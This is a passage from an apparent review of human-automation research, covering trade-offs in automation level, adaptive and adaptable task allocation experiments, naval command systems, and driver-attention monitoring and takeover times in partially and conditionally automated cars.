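The operators' ratings are harder to interpret. The operators may have sensed a real loss that the performance measures were too coarse to detect, or they may have felt less involved without performing any worse. Because the study did not measure routine performance, it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance at failure, although it could still have found that operators did worse when the automation failed.

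Jamieson and Skraaning are right that experiments on students do not establish what happens in control rooms, and those who predict harm there have to demonstrate it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work. However, in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and report confirming some laboratory findings. Still, Johnson (2025), in a research agenda for human-centred industry, cites the meta-analysis and describes the trade-offs as clear, which is more confident than the evidence on failures justifies.

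### Tools that predict how operators will cope

Sebok and Wickens built the trade-off into three software tools for designers and tested each against human performance. The most direct test used an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which 36 trained participants moved a simulated space-station arm around obstacles. They steered by hand, steered with a line showing the recommended path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials with correct coordinates, the researchers supplied wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed.

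More automation made the arm faster and more accurate in routine trials, but led to more collisions and near misses when the coordinates were wrong. The guidance line improved on manual steering with little added risk at failure, while the autopilot brought the largest gains and the largest added risk. This supports the idea that automation is safer when it informs the operator than when it decides. Part of the difference comes from the equipment, though, because an autopilot keeps moving the arm towards the table if the operator does nothing.

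The tool used SEEV, the model of visual attention described earlier, to predict how soon the operator would look at the display that showed the error. An autopilot moves the arm smoothly and seldom seems to fail, so the operator expects little to happen on that display and looks at it less often. Predictions and results correlated at 0.97 across the three conditions, but with only three points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 16% of the time. People also did worse than the model predicted. Wickens suggests that they were looking at the display but thinking about something else.

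Another tool predicts how operators respond when automation fails while they are busy with other work. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent developed it to forecast performance in novel situations (*Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*). It accounts for the degree of automation, its reliability, how noticeable the failure is, and whether the automation gives wrong advice or none. In the test, participants operated the robotic arm while monitoring a simulated cabin's air supply. A decision aid diagnosed air supply faults and recommended repairs until the end of the experiment, when it unexpectedly provided neither.

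Predicted and observed times in the four conditions correlated at 0.99 for detecting a fault and 0.88 for repairing it. With four points, correlations at least this strong would arise by chance 1% and 12% of the time, so the detection prediction is fairly convincing and the repair prediction less so. As with Senders's dials, a high correlation does not establish that the predicted values were right.

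The remaining tool rates the displays of flight computers that plan and steer an aircraft's route. Five raters used it on three designs, and the resulting order matched what experts had expected. A random order would match one time in six, and specialists had created the top-rated design to fix known problems with these displays. The test did not involve pilots responding to a failure. Overall, the evidence supports using the tools to compare designs more than it supports using them to estimate how often an operator will miss a particular failure.

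### Choosing a fixed allocation

A designer who has to choose a degree of automation can compare its benefit in normal operation with the expected cost of failures. Suppose a company can buy an AI system that either flags problems in insurance claims or decides the claims, with a clerk able to overrule it. Flagging saves 3 minutes per claim and deciding saves 5. An error by the system costs an average of 40 minutes if the clerk makes the decision and 180 minutes if the system does, because the clerk is slower to notice and understand the error. With an error rate of f, the net savings are 3 − 40f and 5 − 180f. Deciding is better if

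2 > 140f

or if the system errs in fewer than about 1.4% of claims.

| Error rate | Net saving if it flags problems | Net saving if it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.8 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 3% | 1.8 minutes | −0.4 minutes |

The dispute is over the 140 minutes. If automating the decision added no time when the system failed, the company should always let the system decide. If it added 20 minutes, letting the system decide would be better up to an error rate of 10%. The experiments do not provide this figure for claims or any other job, so the company would have to measure it, for instance by planting errors in a trial.

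It would also have to repeat the measurement if the system improved, because clerks who rarely see an error may take longer to recognise one. If the error rate fell from 3% to 0.5% and the added time rose from 140 to 500 minutes as a result, flagging would still be the better choice, because the break-even rate would drop to 0.4%.

In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and her colleagues found no level below which automation could be increased without drawbacks. This gives no general support to the view, encouraged by Endsley and Kiris's results, that a medium degree of automation is best. Where recovery from failure is a serious concern, Onnasch and her colleagues recommend that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

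Better displays may reduce the harm when automation fails while keeping its benefits when it works. Wickens describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a series of correct recommendations, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights. They coped much better with this first failure, and did slightly better when the aid was right. The research did not test what happens when automation that only informs fails, so it cannot show whether the display would make a system that decides as safe as one that only informs.

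A system that reallocates tasks during work switches between arrangements like these, each with its own benefits and drawbacks. To show that a trigger for switching is worthwhile, a designer has to compare it with the best fixed allocation, because even a badly timed trigger could look useful compared with a poor allocation.

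## Experiments with automation that reallocates tasks during work

A trigger for adaptive automation has to outperform both the best fixed allocation and the same amount of automation switched on at times unrelated to the operator's state. Experiments have often compared adaptive automation with fully manual work instead, but automation can outperform manual work even if it comes on at the wrong times.

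### Separating the timing from the help

Suppose an operator is overloaded for a quarter of the day. They miss 40% of problems while overloaded and 10% otherwise, and automation halves the misses whenever it is on.

| Arrangement | Problems missed |
|---|---|
| No automation | 17.5% |
| Automation on for a quarter of the day, at random | 15.3% |
| Automation on only while the operator is overloaded | 12.5% |
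| Automation on all day | 8.75% |

The well-timed automation lowers the miss rate by 5 percentage points compared with manual work. Having any help accounts for 2.2 of those points, and the timing accounts for the other 2.8. A researcher who compared the automation only with manual work would attribute all 5 points to the timing.

The fixed allocation matters too, as the last row shows. If automation helps whenever it is on and does no harm, the best policy is to leave it on. So adaptive automation makes sense only if constant automation does harm, such as the loss of skill that Bainbridge described or the poor monitoring found in the complacency experiments.

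Researchers use a yoked control to isolate the effect of timing the switches to a person's state. They pair each participant in the adaptive group with someone who receives the same switches at the same times, regardless of their own state. Both people get the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, so they differ only in how well the switches match their state. If the task makes everyone busy at the same time, however, the switches are also partly well timed for the second person, and the comparison measures only what the individual's own signal adds.

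### Giving a task back for ten minutes

In the complacency experiments, people became poor at catching automation failures when reliable automation handled the engine gauges. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a period of manual work would help. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a similar flight simulation, again with automation handling the engine.

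In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. This is called model-based allocation because the timing is based on a prediction about the average operator, not a measurement of the individual. In another group, participants took over the task only if their monitoring so far had not met a criterion. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

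All groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups caught significantly more, even though the automation was running the engine task again. This is good evidence that a short return to manual work improves later monitoring, at least for the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment.

A fixed schedule also worked, and it needs no measurement of the operator, so the experiment is not evidence for a trigger that responds to the individual. A performance trigger might still be useful for sparing good monitors ten minutes of extra work, but to show that it picks the right people, the researchers would have needed a group in which they chose the same number of participants at random. The control groups never did manual engine work, so the experiment cannot show whether ten minutes in the middle of the second session was better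 than ten minutes at some other time.

The scheduled version is easier to copy for managers whose staff supervise AI agents. For example, a clerk whose agent processes invoices could process a few by hand every afternoon. Whether the benefit would last until the next afternoon is unknown.

### Missed changes on a map

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured people's performance during a task to decide when automation should help them. Sixteen people ran five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen from a drone, gave instructions to a ground robot whenever it stopped, answered radio calls addressed to them and pressed a key whenever an icon on a map changed position. Eight icons moved in each mission.

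The icons tested how well the operator was following events. People often miss a change on a busy display, especially if something else flashes at the same moment. In a preliminary experiment without automation, participants noticed 13% of the changes that coincided with a flashing alert from the robot and 35% of the others.

In the main experiment, each participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no aid. In the static condition, an automatic system began identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the same system came on at that point only if the participant had caught fewer than two of the first four changes. The first three rows of the table cover the second half of each mission.

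| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition was significantly better than the static one on every measure in the table except the questions, of which there were only two per half-mission. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the advantage to the trigger's sensitivity to each person's performance. They reported a relative gain in noticed changes of 54% in their results and 34% in their discussion, but the two percentages in the table give 35%.

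The trigger is very unlikely to have caused this gain. The threshold was higher than most people's usual accuracy, so the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those 60, participants got the same aid at the same minute as in the static condition. Even if participants had noticed every change in the four missions without the aid, they would have averaged 55% in the other 60, still 12 points above the static condition. The gain was due either to chance or to some difference between the conditions other than the aid, though the published procedure describes no such difference.

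The experiment also had no condition in which the aid ran for the whole mission. Participants did better on several measures once the aid was on, and the paper describes no errors by it, so leaving it on from the start might have been better.

Four map changes are also too few for a reliable decision about one person. Someone who notices 40% of changes in the long run has about a 48% chance of catching fewer than two out of four and therefore getting help. A longer test would be more accurate but would delay the help, and in this experiment half the mission had already passed before the system decided.

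### Brain activity

The best-known system with a brain-activity trigger, which Alan Pope and colleagues developed in 1995, calculates an engagement index from the operator's EEG signals:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The three terms are the signal's power in the theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 22 Hz) bands. If beta makes up 20% of the total power and the other two together make up 50%, the index is 8. If beta falls to 15% and the others rise to 60%, the index drops to 5, which indicates a less engaged operator. To keep engagement steady, the system gives the operator a tracking task when the index falls below their usual level and automates the task when the index rises above it.

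Early tests of the system were encouraging, but their comparisons were weak. Frederick Freeman and colleagues found better tracking with this rule than with its reverse, which automates the task when engagement is low and so pushes engagement to extremes. This result doesn't show that the rule is better than having no rule. In 2000, Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues found that tracking was about 15% better with the system than under fully manual control, but the improvement could have come from having any automation rather than from its timing.

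Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues added the yoked control in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In their first experiment, 40 students completed three 15-minute trials in which they did a tracking task, managed fuel and watched for failures of an automated gauge monitor. They also had to remember what several other displays showed. For half the students, their own EEG switched the tracking task between manual and automatic. Each of the others received the same switching schedule as one of those students. A second experiment, with another 40 students, replaced the EEG with a button and again used yoked partners. The researchers dropped four students from each experiment who could not do the tasks adequately.

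| | Own EEG | Yoked to EEG group | Own button | Yoked to button group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Automation failures caught | 86.6% | 77.1% | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| Display values recalled | 68.1% | 60.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

In the EEG experiment, none of the differences between the two groups was significant. The students whose own brain activity controlled the switching caught more failures and rated their workload lower, but did slightly worse at tracking, the task the system switched. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the groups may have set slightly different priorities among the tasks.

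The experiment was too small to show that the trigger had no effect. The difference in failures caught is about 0.37 standard deviations, and an experiment with 18 people per group has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The EEG trigger has not shown a general benefit over arbitrary timing, and a large benefit seems unlikely.

Bailey and colleagues did find one benefit for students who scored high on the complacency questionnaire described earlier. Among students on someone else's schedule, high scorers recalled fewer display values than low scorers, but among students whose own EEG set the schedule, the two groups did about equally well. A system like this might therefore help people who are prone to complacency.

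That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The analysis tested more than 60 effects across the five measures, so about three would reach significance by chance. Bailey and colleagues had predicted a benefit for complacency-prone students, but they expected it in failure detection, where none appeared.

### Naval command and control

The crew of a warship's command centre must identify every aircraft and vessel within range and decide which are threats. Because the work comes in bursts and some mistakes are fatal, it suits automation triggered by workload as well as by critical events. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a Dutch system that uses both triggers.

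The critical-event part covers tasks the crew has missed. If the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance, or identified an approaching aircraft by a set range, the computer deals with that one object. It does so whether or not the operator is overloaded, because a person with time to spare can also overlook something. A separate mechanism handles general overload by taking over part of the routine work and returning it when the workload falls.

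To detect overload, the computer assesses every object independently, in parallel with the operator. A growing number of disagreements suggests that the operator's understanding of the situation is out of date. The system combines this measure with the operator's reaction times and the number and type of objects present. De Greef and Arciszewski found neither disagreements nor reaction times satisfactory as the only trigger, since significant events are few and reaction times vary widely.

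The same approach could work for office tasks. An AI system could classify customer complaints alongside an employee and offer help when the two start to disagree more often. But more disagreement could also mean that the complaints are of a kind the AI handles badly, in which case it should not take over.

Eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of experience, tested an adaptive version of the system against a non-adaptive one in demanding 20-minute scenarios. They performed clearly better with the adaptive version, but their workload ratings and trust in the system did not differ between versions. Because the participants were experienced and the missions were semi-realistic, this result is more relevant to real work than the results of the student experiments.

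The comparison does not separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the help itself, because no condition gave the same help at other times. The adaptive version relied mostly on performance measures and less on the number of objects, so the result provides little evidence about the critical-event part. That part acts as a safety net, which is hard to evaluate in a short experiment because a good crew should rarely need it.

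A separate experiment tested whether a computer can estimate workload from the situation alone. Students handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 aircraft and ships nearby, of which 1, 7 or 16, respectively, behaved in a hostile way. Their workload ratings rose significantly at each step, so a system could predict an overload as soon as the objects appear, before performance falls. But the total number of objects and the number of hostile ones rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Estimating workload when many harmless ships arrive at once requires knowing how much each contributes.

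### The cost of each switch

The operator has to notice each reallocation and adjust to it. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, measured this burden using a later version of the flight tasks that Bailey and colleagues had used. Rowan ran three studies with 40 participants each, most of them military officers at graduate school. In the third study, the conditions changed every 5 minutes during a 20-minute session, and the tracking task was manual in some periods and automatic in others.

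Automatic tracking reduced workload overall. But pupil size and participants' own ratings suggested that switching it on or off raised workload for up to 30 seconds each time. The amount of other work also changed between some of the periods, which could explain part of the rise. Performance did not differ measurably around the switches, but the software recorded it only as five-second averages, so a brief lapse could have gone unnoticed.

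Extra effort that lasts 30 seconds matters little if switches are rare. Rowan added three switches to a computer model of a 20-minute session, and the predicted average workload rose by 4% to 8%, although this depends on values that Rowan assumed for the effort of switching. If switches are frequent, the extra effort can cancel out what the automation saves. For example, if automation lowers an operator's workload by 10 points while it is on, and switching it on and off each adds 10 points for 30 seconds, it has to stay on for a minute before it saves any effort.

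In the EEG experiment, the automation stayed on for an average of only ten seconds at a time. If Rowan's estimate applies to that task, the effect of a switch lasted longer than the automation's help, which could be one reason the EEG trigger produced no clear gain. The yoked students had the same number of switches, so this would have affected both groups equally.

In Rowan's second study, six participants misread whether the tracking task was manual or automatic. Rowan expanded the training for the third study, and the display gave six separate cues, but 15 of the 40 participants still did not immediately notice that automatic tracking had started. A person who misses this change wastes effort on a task the computer is already doing. Mistakes that lead a person to skip necessary work are more dangerous. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that an AI agent still asks before publishing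 a file may not check what it has already published.

Participants missed a change that six cues announced, so adding more cues may not help. Rowan suggests that the tracking task took up the attention they needed to notice the cues. This is a problem for any trigger designed to respond to overload, because it switches the automation when the operator is least able to notice.

Help can also arrive too late. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that the body reacts only after workload has risen, so a physiological trigger lags. The signal can also be ambiguous, because operators who put in more effort may show signs of strain while still performing well. The EEG system averaged the signal over 20 seconds, so after a sudden change the average took about ten seconds to move halfway to its new level. If the system reacts ten seconds into a one-minute overload and the operator needs another 30 seconds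 to adjust, only 20 seconds of full benefit remain.

A designer can reduce switching by changing the rule for handing the task back. *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* (Rusnock, 2013) compared such rules in a computer simulation of an operator who receives reports from several unmanned vehicles. Keeping the automation on for a fixed period reduced workload more, while handing the task back once workload fell below a limit was better for the operator's awareness of the situation. Rusnock checked the basic workload model against data from people, but the comparison of the rules is a prediction that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

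### Letting the operator decide

In adaptable automation the operator decides when to reallocate tasks, so nobody has to guess from brain signals whether the operator wants help. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), an American contractor, argued for this approach in its work on unmanned vehicles. It compared the operator to a supervisor who chooses when to delegate work to a subordinate, and acknowledged that few experiments had tested the idea with such vehicles. An operator who starts the automation also knows that it is running, which should prevent the confusion that Rowan observed.

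The main objection to letting operators decide when to get help is that deciding is itself a task. An operator has to judge how well they are doing and whether help would be worth the interruption. De Greef and Arciszewski think an overloaded operator would very likely neglect this judgment.

Bailey and colleagues tested this more directly by letting students press the space bar whenever they liked to automate tracking for ten seconds. Their yoked partners received the automation at the same times but had no control over it. The students who controlled the automation rated their workload 13 points higher than their partners did and made 43% larger errors in managing fuel, and both differences were significant. The yoked students did better even though they could not know when the next switch would come, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

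The extra workload more likely came from having to keep considering whether to press the button than from pressing it. Most students used the automation for only about 7% of the time, or roughly 19 presses in 45 minutes. Those who used it more often did worse at tracking and reported a higher workload, which Bailey and colleagues attribute to the burden of managing the automation. It could also be that students used the automation more because they were struggling.

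Bailey and colleagues then compared the students whose EEG controlled the switching with those who had the button. The EEG group rated their workload 20% lower, and the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that a brain-based system may have a distinct advantage over one that the operator controls.

The yoked groups rated their workload at 63.3 and 60.5, close to the EEG group's 58.6 and well below the button group's 73.5. This is fairly good evidence that choosing when to automate the tracking added to the workload, but weak evidence that the EEG trigger reduced it. On these figures, a system that automated the tracking at arbitrary times would have had most of the EEG trigger's advantage over the button. The students also took part in two separate experiments, and the EEG and button groups did not necessarily get the same amount of automation.

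How much workload choosing adds probably depends on how often the operator has to do it. When help lasts ten seconds, the operator has to decide again almost immediately, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods, or periods whose length the operator sets, might work better. Many decisions about AI agents are less frequent. A manager who hands an agent a report to draft makes one decision for an hour of work, so the 13 extra points of workload from a ten-second button are a poor estimate of the workload that decision adds.

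An operator could also choose the rule in advance and let the computer apply it. For example, an office worker could tell an agent to answer routine messages during meetings and stop when they end. The operator keeps the authority and does not have to decide while busy. The operator would still have to remember which rules are in force, and Rowan's participants had trouble keeping track of even a single task with two settings.

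## Studies of drivers who share control with automation

Driving is probably the largest test of attention triggers outside the laboratory, because cars on sale already measure where the driver is looking and act on the result. According to a project report from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, Toyota put the first driver camera in a production car, a Lexus, in 2006. The camera was used to adjust the threshold of the collision warning so that drivers would get fewer unnecessary alerts, rather than to warn them about distraction. A driver watching the road has usually noticed that the car in front is braking and does not need a warning.

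### Partial and conditional automation

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards organisation. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film, because the car monitors the road and gives notice when the driver has to take over.

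The two levels also differ in law. The regulation on level 2 systems on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that they assist drivers but never replace them. In Feigh and Pritchett's terms, the car has authority over the steering while the driver remains responsible for control. Automated lane keeping, by contrast, performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

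At level 2, the driver's monitoring is a safeguard, and a camera can check whether the driver is still doing it. At level 3, the driver does not have to monitor anything, but the car's designers have to allow enough time for the driver to resume driving.

### How the AttenD algorithm works

The Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute developed AttenD, an attention model that acts as a trigger, to warn distracted drivers. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher describe the algorithm in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*. An eye tracker registers whether the driver is looking at the "field relevant for driving", the view through the windows within a circle 90 degrees across, excluding the mirrors. The algorithm keeps a buffer of up to two seconds, which empties while the driver looks elsewhere. It refills when the driver looks back, after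 a delay of 0.1 seconds for the eyes and mind to readjust to the road. When the buffer is empty, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

In the following trace, a driver is entering an address on a navigation screen. The trace assumes that the buffer loses one second for every second the driver looks away and refills at the same rate.

| Driver looks at | For | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
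| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.6 s | 1.5 s |
| Screen | 1.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Screen | 0.7 s | 0 (warning) |

The warning comes after four seconds, although the longest look at the screen lasts 1.2 seconds. A rule that considered each look separately would detect nothing unusual unless its limit was very short. AttenD responds to the total because it carries over part of each look to the next.

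Drivers need to look at the mirrors and speedometer, so AttenD starts to empty the buffer only after the first second of such a look. A 0.9-second look at a mirror therefore does not reduce the buffer, and a 1.4-second look reduces it by 0.4 seconds. AttenD also withholds the warning at 50 km/h or below, and when the driver is signalling, braking or steering sharply, presumably because these actions suggest that the driver is already responding to traffic.

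Small details of the rule can have large effects. With the same rates, a driver who alternates one second on the screen with one second on the road loses 0.1 seconds in each cycle because of the delay, and gets a warning after 21 seconds. If each look at the road lasted 1.1 seconds, the driver could continue indefinitely without a warning.

A simulator experiment with 21 drivers casts doubt on such a quick refill. The road view disappeared for two seconds at a time while the drivers looked down at a device. Between these periods, 11 of them saw the road for two seconds and 10 saw it for six. AttenD's buffer would refill to 1.9 seconds in the first group and 2.0 in the second, so it would rate them as almost equally attentive. But the car's position in its lane varied 325% more than in normal driving for the first group and 43% more for the second. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, five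 of the 11 drivers in the first group crashed into it, compared with one of the 10 in the second. The difference in crashes could easily be due to chance, but the difference in lane keeping was statistically significant. Drivers evidently need more than two seconds to recover from looking away for two seconds.

### A field test of the warnings

Kircher and colleagues tested AttenD with seven people who drove an instrumented car for an average of 4,350 km each. For about ten days, the system recorded when it would have issued a warning, without issuing it. For the next three weeks, it warned drivers by vibrating the seat until they looked back at the road or two seconds had passed.

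The warnings made no visible difference to how quickly drivers returned their attention to the road. Kircher and colleagues suggest that a vibrating seat may not prompt people to look up. There may also have been little room for improvement, because drivers who look at a screen usually look back soon without help. The warnings also did not become less frequent, so the drivers had not learned to avoid them.

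A further analysis, *A Gaze-Based Driver Distraction Warning System and Its Effect on Visual Behavior* (Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher, 2013), found small changes. The time from a warning to full attention fell from 6.02 to 5.46 seconds, and periods of switching between the road and something else shortened from 9.94 to 9.20 seconds. Drivers also looked more at the rear-view mirror and less at the centre console. But the time from full attention to a warning also fell, from 3.20 to 3.03 seconds, which is hard to count as an improvement. Ahlstrom and colleagues describe a trend towards better visual behaviour but do not generalise from seven drivers. Because the silent period always came first, the changes could also reflect growing familiarity with the car.

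The test also raises doubts about the trigger's timing. Kircher and colleagues compared AttenD with the share of time drivers spent looking at the centre of the road. This share was about 70% for attentive drivers but had already fallen to about 40% ten seconds before a warning. An earlier trigger might therefore be possible, but it would also fire during dips in attention that drivers were about to correct on their own.

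The eye tracker also tended to lose the driver's eyes just when distraction occurred. Kircher and colleagues had selected drivers without glasses, beards or heavy mascara, so tracking would probably be worse among the general public. The number of warnings varied greatly between drivers, averaging 564 with a standard deviation of 544.

### When looking away is not inattention

AttenD treats a two-second look at the radio the same on an empty motorway as in dense traffic. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, who had both worked on AttenD, proposed a different standard in *Minimum Required Attention*. Under this standard, a driver is attentive if they take in the minimum information the situation requires for safe driving. They may use any remaining capacity to look at something else.

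Under this theory, a driver on a straight and empty road can look at the radio for two and a half seconds without being inattentive. A driver who joins a motorway without checking for traffic alongside is inattentive, even if they look straight ahead the whole time. AttenD would warn the first driver and not the second. The theory sets only a minimum for each thing the driver has to check, whereas SEEV prescribes how to divide attention.

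Kircher and Ahlström's concept of minimum required attention sets the criteria for attentiveness beforehand, so that drivers are not judged by the outcome. Many of the roughly 50 definitions of driver distraction identify it only after the fact, Medical Xpress (2016) reports. Under such definitions, a driver's look at the radio seems inattentive if a child runs into the road at that moment, but harmless otherwise. Moray and Inagaki similarly wanted researchers to calculate how often an operator should look before calling anyone complacent.

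Experiments in which drivers voluntarily go without seeing the road support the idea of spare capacity. In one, 25 people drove on a motorway without incident while wearing goggles that they could darken with a finger switch. In simulators, drivers chose to go without vision less often and for shorter periods near junctions and oncoming traffic. In another simulator experiment, researchers permanently blacked out the view of 22 drivers. The average time before they crashed or left the road was at least twice as long as drivers usually chose to go without seeing. Drivers therefore seem to keep a safety margin. But a lack of crashes does not prove that they saw enough, since they may have been lucky that nothing unexpected happened.

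*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes AttenD2.0, an attempt to turn the theory into a trigger. AttenD2.0 has several buffers instead of one, and *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* explains that each corresponds to something the driver has to check, such as the road ahead or a mirror. Some buffers are always present, while others are added when the situation requires them, for example near a slip road. The driver counts as inattentive if any buffer empties, even if they are looking straight ahead.

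An early version of this approach was much more selective than a simple limit on looking away. In a simulator, sixteen professional bus drivers sometimes had to operate a ticket machine while driving.

| | Flagged while using the ticket machine | Flagged in comparable normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| Several buffers | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| More than 2 s away from the road centre | 95.3% | 50.9% |

Drivers were 5.7 times as likely to trigger the buffers when using the ticket machine as when driving normally, but only 1.9 times as likely to trigger the simple rule. The simple rule flagged half of ordinary driving, which is far too much because drivers have to look around bends and across junctions. But these figures do not show how good the buffers are, because nobody knows how many uses of the ticket machine were dangerous. If most were, the buffers missed most of the danger.

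Kircher and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with the original AttenD, because researchers have no accepted independent measure of distraction. American research also suggests that any single rule has limits. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, compared four detection algorithms in a driving simulator, their performance varied with the type of road and the distracting task. In Safe-D's *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness Through Driver Monitoring*, Virginia Tech researchers conclude that glance location alone cannot establish whether a driver is attentive, and they recommend also using at least the car's speed.

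The difficulty in applying a theory of minimum attention is deciding what each situation requires. Traffic engineers can list what a driver needs to check near a slip road. Such a list would be harder to write for the supervisor of an AI agent that books travel one hour and edits a contract the next.

### The Euro NCAP limit on long glances

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, counts a single look away from the road as long if it lasts at least three seconds, according to Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026). Testers can check this fixed limit. Euro NCAP also distinguishes looks related to driving, such as at a mirror, from unrelated ones, such as at the entertainment system.

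Seeing Machines, which supplies driver-monitoring systems, reports that looking at something unrelated to driving for more than two seconds doubles the risk of a crash. If so, the risk would already be higher before the three-second limit is reached. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in that extra second. A shorter limit would catch more of the dangerous glances but would also alert more drivers who were about to look up.

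Long looks at the rear-view mirrors seem to carry less risk and may even be protective, which is a reason to allow more time for them. Seeing Machines, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, says this requires more accurate tracking. The claim is plausible, because a camera has to distinguish a look at the mirror from a look at something close to it.

A simulator study of 126 drivers gives some experimental support for a rule that limits the length of single looks. Tasks that held the drivers' gaze led to later reactions and more severe outcomes than tasks that let them alternate between the task and the road. But such a rule does not cover the driver in the AttenD trace above, who looked at the screen for 2.9 of four seconds in looks that each lasted less than two seconds.

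### How long drivers take to resume control

At level 3, a driver may have been reading for an hour when the car asks them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, on how long drivers take to respond. Take-over time was the time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Some of the experiments used level 2 automation.

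The experiments produced 520 averages for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues then compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to see what affected the time.

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
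| Traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

The first row explains much of the wide range. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover time depends on their motivation as well as their ability. In the experiment with the slowest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over. Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, since older drivers could make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

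A fast reaction is not necessarily safe. Drivers react fastest in urgent situations, which are the most dangerous, and in some experiments they then braked or steered violently. A driver who swerves after one and a half seconds without checking the next lane has a better takeover time than one who takes five seconds to check it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time. They recommend giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect problems further ahead.

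Earlier work, including Jonas Radlmayr and Klaus Bengler's review of 11 experiments, found that more time also improves the quality of the takeover. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, attributes this finding to the meta-analysis, which summarises that work but did not measure quality.

Average takeover times also conceal the slow drivers who are most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82. If times in one condition averaged three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of drivers would take longer than seven seconds. If a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average and the standard deviation grew in proportion, that share would rise about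 fivefold, to about 10%.

The slowest takeovers in real driving may be slower than these experiments suggest. Drivers who did not react at all had no takeover time to record, so the published averages leave them out. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car on a road or test track, and participants in a simulator expect something to happen. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, whereas a car owner might go for months without needing to take over. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not recommend a safe amount of warning time. Earlier reviews had judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate.

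### What the car does if the driver does not respond

If a few drivers will always be too slow to take over, a safe system needs a plan for when nobody does. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires such a plan for automated lane keeping systems. The regulation has 57 parties and came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, according to the United Nations treaty record. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Drivers can activate these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

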